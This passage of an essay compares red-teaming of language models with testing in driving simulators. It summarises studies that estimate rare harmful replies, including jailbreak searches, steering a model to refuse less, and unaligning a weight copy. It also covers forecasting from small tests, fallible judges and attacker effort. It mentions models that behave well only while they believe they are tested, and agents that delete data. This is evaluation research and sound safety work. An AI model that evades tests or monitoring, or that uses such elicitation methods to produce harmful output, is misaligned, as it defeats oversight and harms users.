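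Two methods used importance sampling. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, borrowing an idea from a known algorithm for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). Adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if testers can calculate the weights. This condition is hard to meet because testers must know how likely each prompt was under both the search and ordinary use.

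Another method estimates the probability of failure without finding a failing input. It splits the model's internal state for each sample into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method beat random sampling but not importance sampling. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

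Such methods could still be useful where a search cannot find a failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. If failure means producing one chosen hash, nobody can find an input that causes it, but its probability is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. A failed search on a language model may likewise mean that failures are hard to find rather than rare.

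### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the prompt fixed and studied the replies. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. The table compares one reply per request, built from the most probable tokens, with 10,000 random replies per request:

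| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one reply each | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request counts in the last column even if 9,999 of its replies were refusals, so 74.0 percent is not the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful replies. To estimate that rate for each request, Angell and colleagues built a less safe version of the model as the proposal distribution, adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state to make refusals less likely. To keep the importance weights stable, they blended the altered model with the original at each token, or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They chose the strength of these settings with the cross-entropy method. The resulting estimates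 matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

They also found that rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, even when the rewording isn't meant as an attack. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how often users who ask for the same thing in different words will get a harmful reply.

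*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reaches rarer events by changing the model's weights. It also keeps the prompt fixed, and works as follows:

1. Copy the model and add a small set of adjustable weights to the copy.
2. Generate 128 replies from the copy.
3. Adjust the weights to raise a score that tends to go with the event, minus a penalty for departing from the original model.
4. Increase the penalty if a few replies dominate the importance weights, and reduce it if they don't.
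5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Then freeze the copy, generate new replies and reweight them.

Step 3 needs a score because the event almost never occurs at first, so the event alone can't guide the search. For example, if the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the score could be the probability of a delete command. The penalty guards against mode collapse. If the penalty is too small, the copy learns only a few ways of causing the event, and the estimate is far too low.

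The researchers tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 0.12 and 2.6 billion parameters. In most of these events, a particular word appeared within the next 10 to 50 tokens. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95 percent of estimates based on 128 replies from the trained copy were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method needed on average over 800 times less computation than random sampling, including the training.

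The advantage was much smaller when three words had to appear in any order. For the rarest such event, with a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, the method needed 11 times less computation. For the most common one, with a probability of 0.66 percent, it needed about 146 times more, because training the copy takes the same amount of computation however easy the event is to observe. The researchers chose words because they could calculate the true probabilities precisely. Nobody knows the true probability that an agent will carry out a harmful plan over hundreds of steps, so there is nothing to check an estimate against, and finding a good score for step 3 would be harder.

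### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst of 100,000 queries will be after testing only 1,000. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Like a car's distance from a collision, this probability indicates how close a test came to failure. If two queries both lead to refusals, one with a probability of 10⁻³ is still much closer to failure than one with 10⁻⁹.

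They convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. Extending the line to larger n gives the forecast. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and if the line holds, it shrinks by another third each time n grows tenfold. The forecast probability is then about 0.2 percent for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000.

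Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on Claude models, using queries that another model had written to obtain harmful information. From tests with 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecast too low a value 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight line.

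In most of these tests, the unwanted behaviour was one exact sentence, and the researchers could calculate its probability without generating replies. In a smaller test, they sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the unwanted behaviour more than half the time.

The forecasts are probably good enough to warn a developer that a behaviour will appear after release, but not to show that it won't. They also depend on users sending the same kinds of queries as the testers did. A driving simulation relies on a similar assumption about weather and traffic, although user behaviour changes much faster than weather patterns.

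### Repetition and weak attackers

Red-teaming programs also suffer from mode collapse. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes training a prompt generator with reinforcement learning, with a reward term for varied prompts. The generator's prompts led to toxic text 31 percent of the time on average, while under 1 percent of the model's unprompted text was toxic. When the researchers removed the variety term, the generator mostly repeated two words, and none of the resulting text was toxic. This is worse than the usual collapse in driving searches, where the search keeps returning a real failure.

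Differently worded prompts can still exploit the same weakness, though. A search that rephrases one starting prompt 500 times may return 500 successful transcripts that all rely on the same trick. As with crashes, developers learn more by fixing one failure and rerunning the others than by counting transcripts.

A repaired model needs a new search, because the old one was adapted to the unrepaired model. Hardy and colleagues trained GPT-2 to avoid the kind of text their attackers write. The average harm score of its replies fell by 44 percent in one test and 52 percent in another. But in both tests they used an attacker they had already trained, and they didn't let it adapt to the repaired model.

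The share of attacks that succeed also depends heavily on the attacker. When Hardy and colleagues tried four attackers on four models, the attacker based on Mistral 7B got average harm scores of 0.66 to 0.76 on all four models, while the one based on TinyLlama, a smaller model, got 0.06 to 0.07. A developer who had used only the TinyLlama attacker might have concluded that the models were fairly safe. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) states that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". As with AST's success rates, neither result is an estimate of how often users will see harmful text.

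### A judge that makes mistakes

A driving simulator can calculate the distance between a car and a pedestrian exactly, but deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful requires judgment. Automated red-teaming usually leaves that judgment to a model, which can be wrong. In one example from *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the model judging toxicity gave a probability of 0.987 to a chatbot's polite explanation that cats can't be friends with humans.

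A search will find such mistakes and return to them, just as a search for crashes returns to a bug in the simulator. The same study reports that none of its human participants got a reply with a toxicity probability above 0.5, and concludes that automatic red-teaming finds cases that people miss. The program may have had an advantage partly because it learned what the judge scores wrongly, which the human participants had little opportunity to do.

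Even a very accurate judge can distort results when it checks enough replies. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, and checks 10,000 replies to each request. Even if the model always refuses, the judge will flag at least one reply for 63 percent of requests, which is close to Angell and colleagues' result for Qwen2.5-7B. Their result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that their judge was more accurate than this. It flagged replies for only 17.9 percent of requests, so its error rate on Olmo's replies can't have been much above one in 50,000. The judge could still make more mistakes on another model's style of writing, and people would have to read a sample of the flagged replies to find out. For EvoTox, experts did compare replies, and rated those to the evolved prompts as significantly more toxic than those to the starting prompts.

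People may also disagree about what counts as harm. An explanation of how a scam works could help a fraudster or warn a victim. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that harm depends on social and cultural context, while Llama Guard classifies only the text. Testers can also raise or lower the number of failures by moving the judge's threshold. They can do the same in a driving test that counts near misses, but the number of collisions doesn't depend on a threshold.

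### No physics, and users who learn

Engineers can discard a simulated failure as impossible if it requires a car to jump sideways at 80 m/s. But a user can type any string of characters into a language model, so testers can reject a strange prompt only for being improbable. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences.

Red-teaming results are in one respect easier to interpret than results from driving simulations. Some crashes are unavoidable, but a language model can nearly always decline to answer, so testers rarely have to ask whether it had a safe option. They do have to check that the model remains useful, because a model that refuses everything would pass every test for harmful replies.

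Users also react to the model. A prompt that makes a language model fail can spread to thousands of people within hours, whereas fog doesn't become more common because a detector fails in it. The distribution of inputs can therefore change while the model stays the same, which makes any estimate based on last month's conversations out of date. Jones and colleagues say that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and leave the effect on their forecasts to future work.

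The model may even recognise that it is being tested. A second model could check the first one's written reasoning for signs of this, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Wu and Hilton discuss the danger of a model behaving well only while it believes it is being tested. They suggest choosing a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability to every input the model could meet after release, and estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic. Their methods are far from able to do this for a large model.

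### When an attacker chooses the prompt

An input's likelihood in ordinary use may matter much less for language models than for cars. Someone who wants harmful text looks for a prompt that works, however odd it is, rather than picking one at random from ordinary conversations. Wu and Hilton note that this can make very rare inputs much more likely. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and ordinary conversations fail once in a million. Attackers then cause 98 percent of the failures, and a search that ignores improbable prompts could miss nearly all of them.

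This is a good reason not to rely on AST's reward alone, but probability still matters. Attackers have limited time and skill, so the effort an attack takes could partly replace its likelihood in ordinary use. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes one such measure, the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works against a model's safety rules in general. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. However, effort measures only how hard an attack is to discover, and copying a published attack takes seconds.

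The randomness of replies also limits attackers. An attacker needs about two attempts with a prompt that works half the time, but about 10,000 with one that works once in 10,000 times, which gives the company running the model a good chance of noticing and blocking the attacker. Angell and colleagues' estimates are therefore also useful against attackers, provided they cover the wordings an attacker would try.

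Many failures also involve no attacker. An agent may delete a customer's files during an ordinary task, or a chatbot may give a worried patient dangerous advice. How often each input occurs matters as much for these failures as it does in driving. Jones and colleagues warn that optimising for a behaviour can find examples too rare to occur in practice, and developers who fix those first will leave users exposed to more common failures.

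It therefore makes sense to search for both kinds of failure and report them separately. Failures in ordinary use can be ranked by probability and harm, and attacks by the effort they require and the harm they cause. Combining the two into a single failure rate would require knowing what share of users are attackers. Developers can only guess that share before release, and it can rise sharply once somebody posts a prompt that works.
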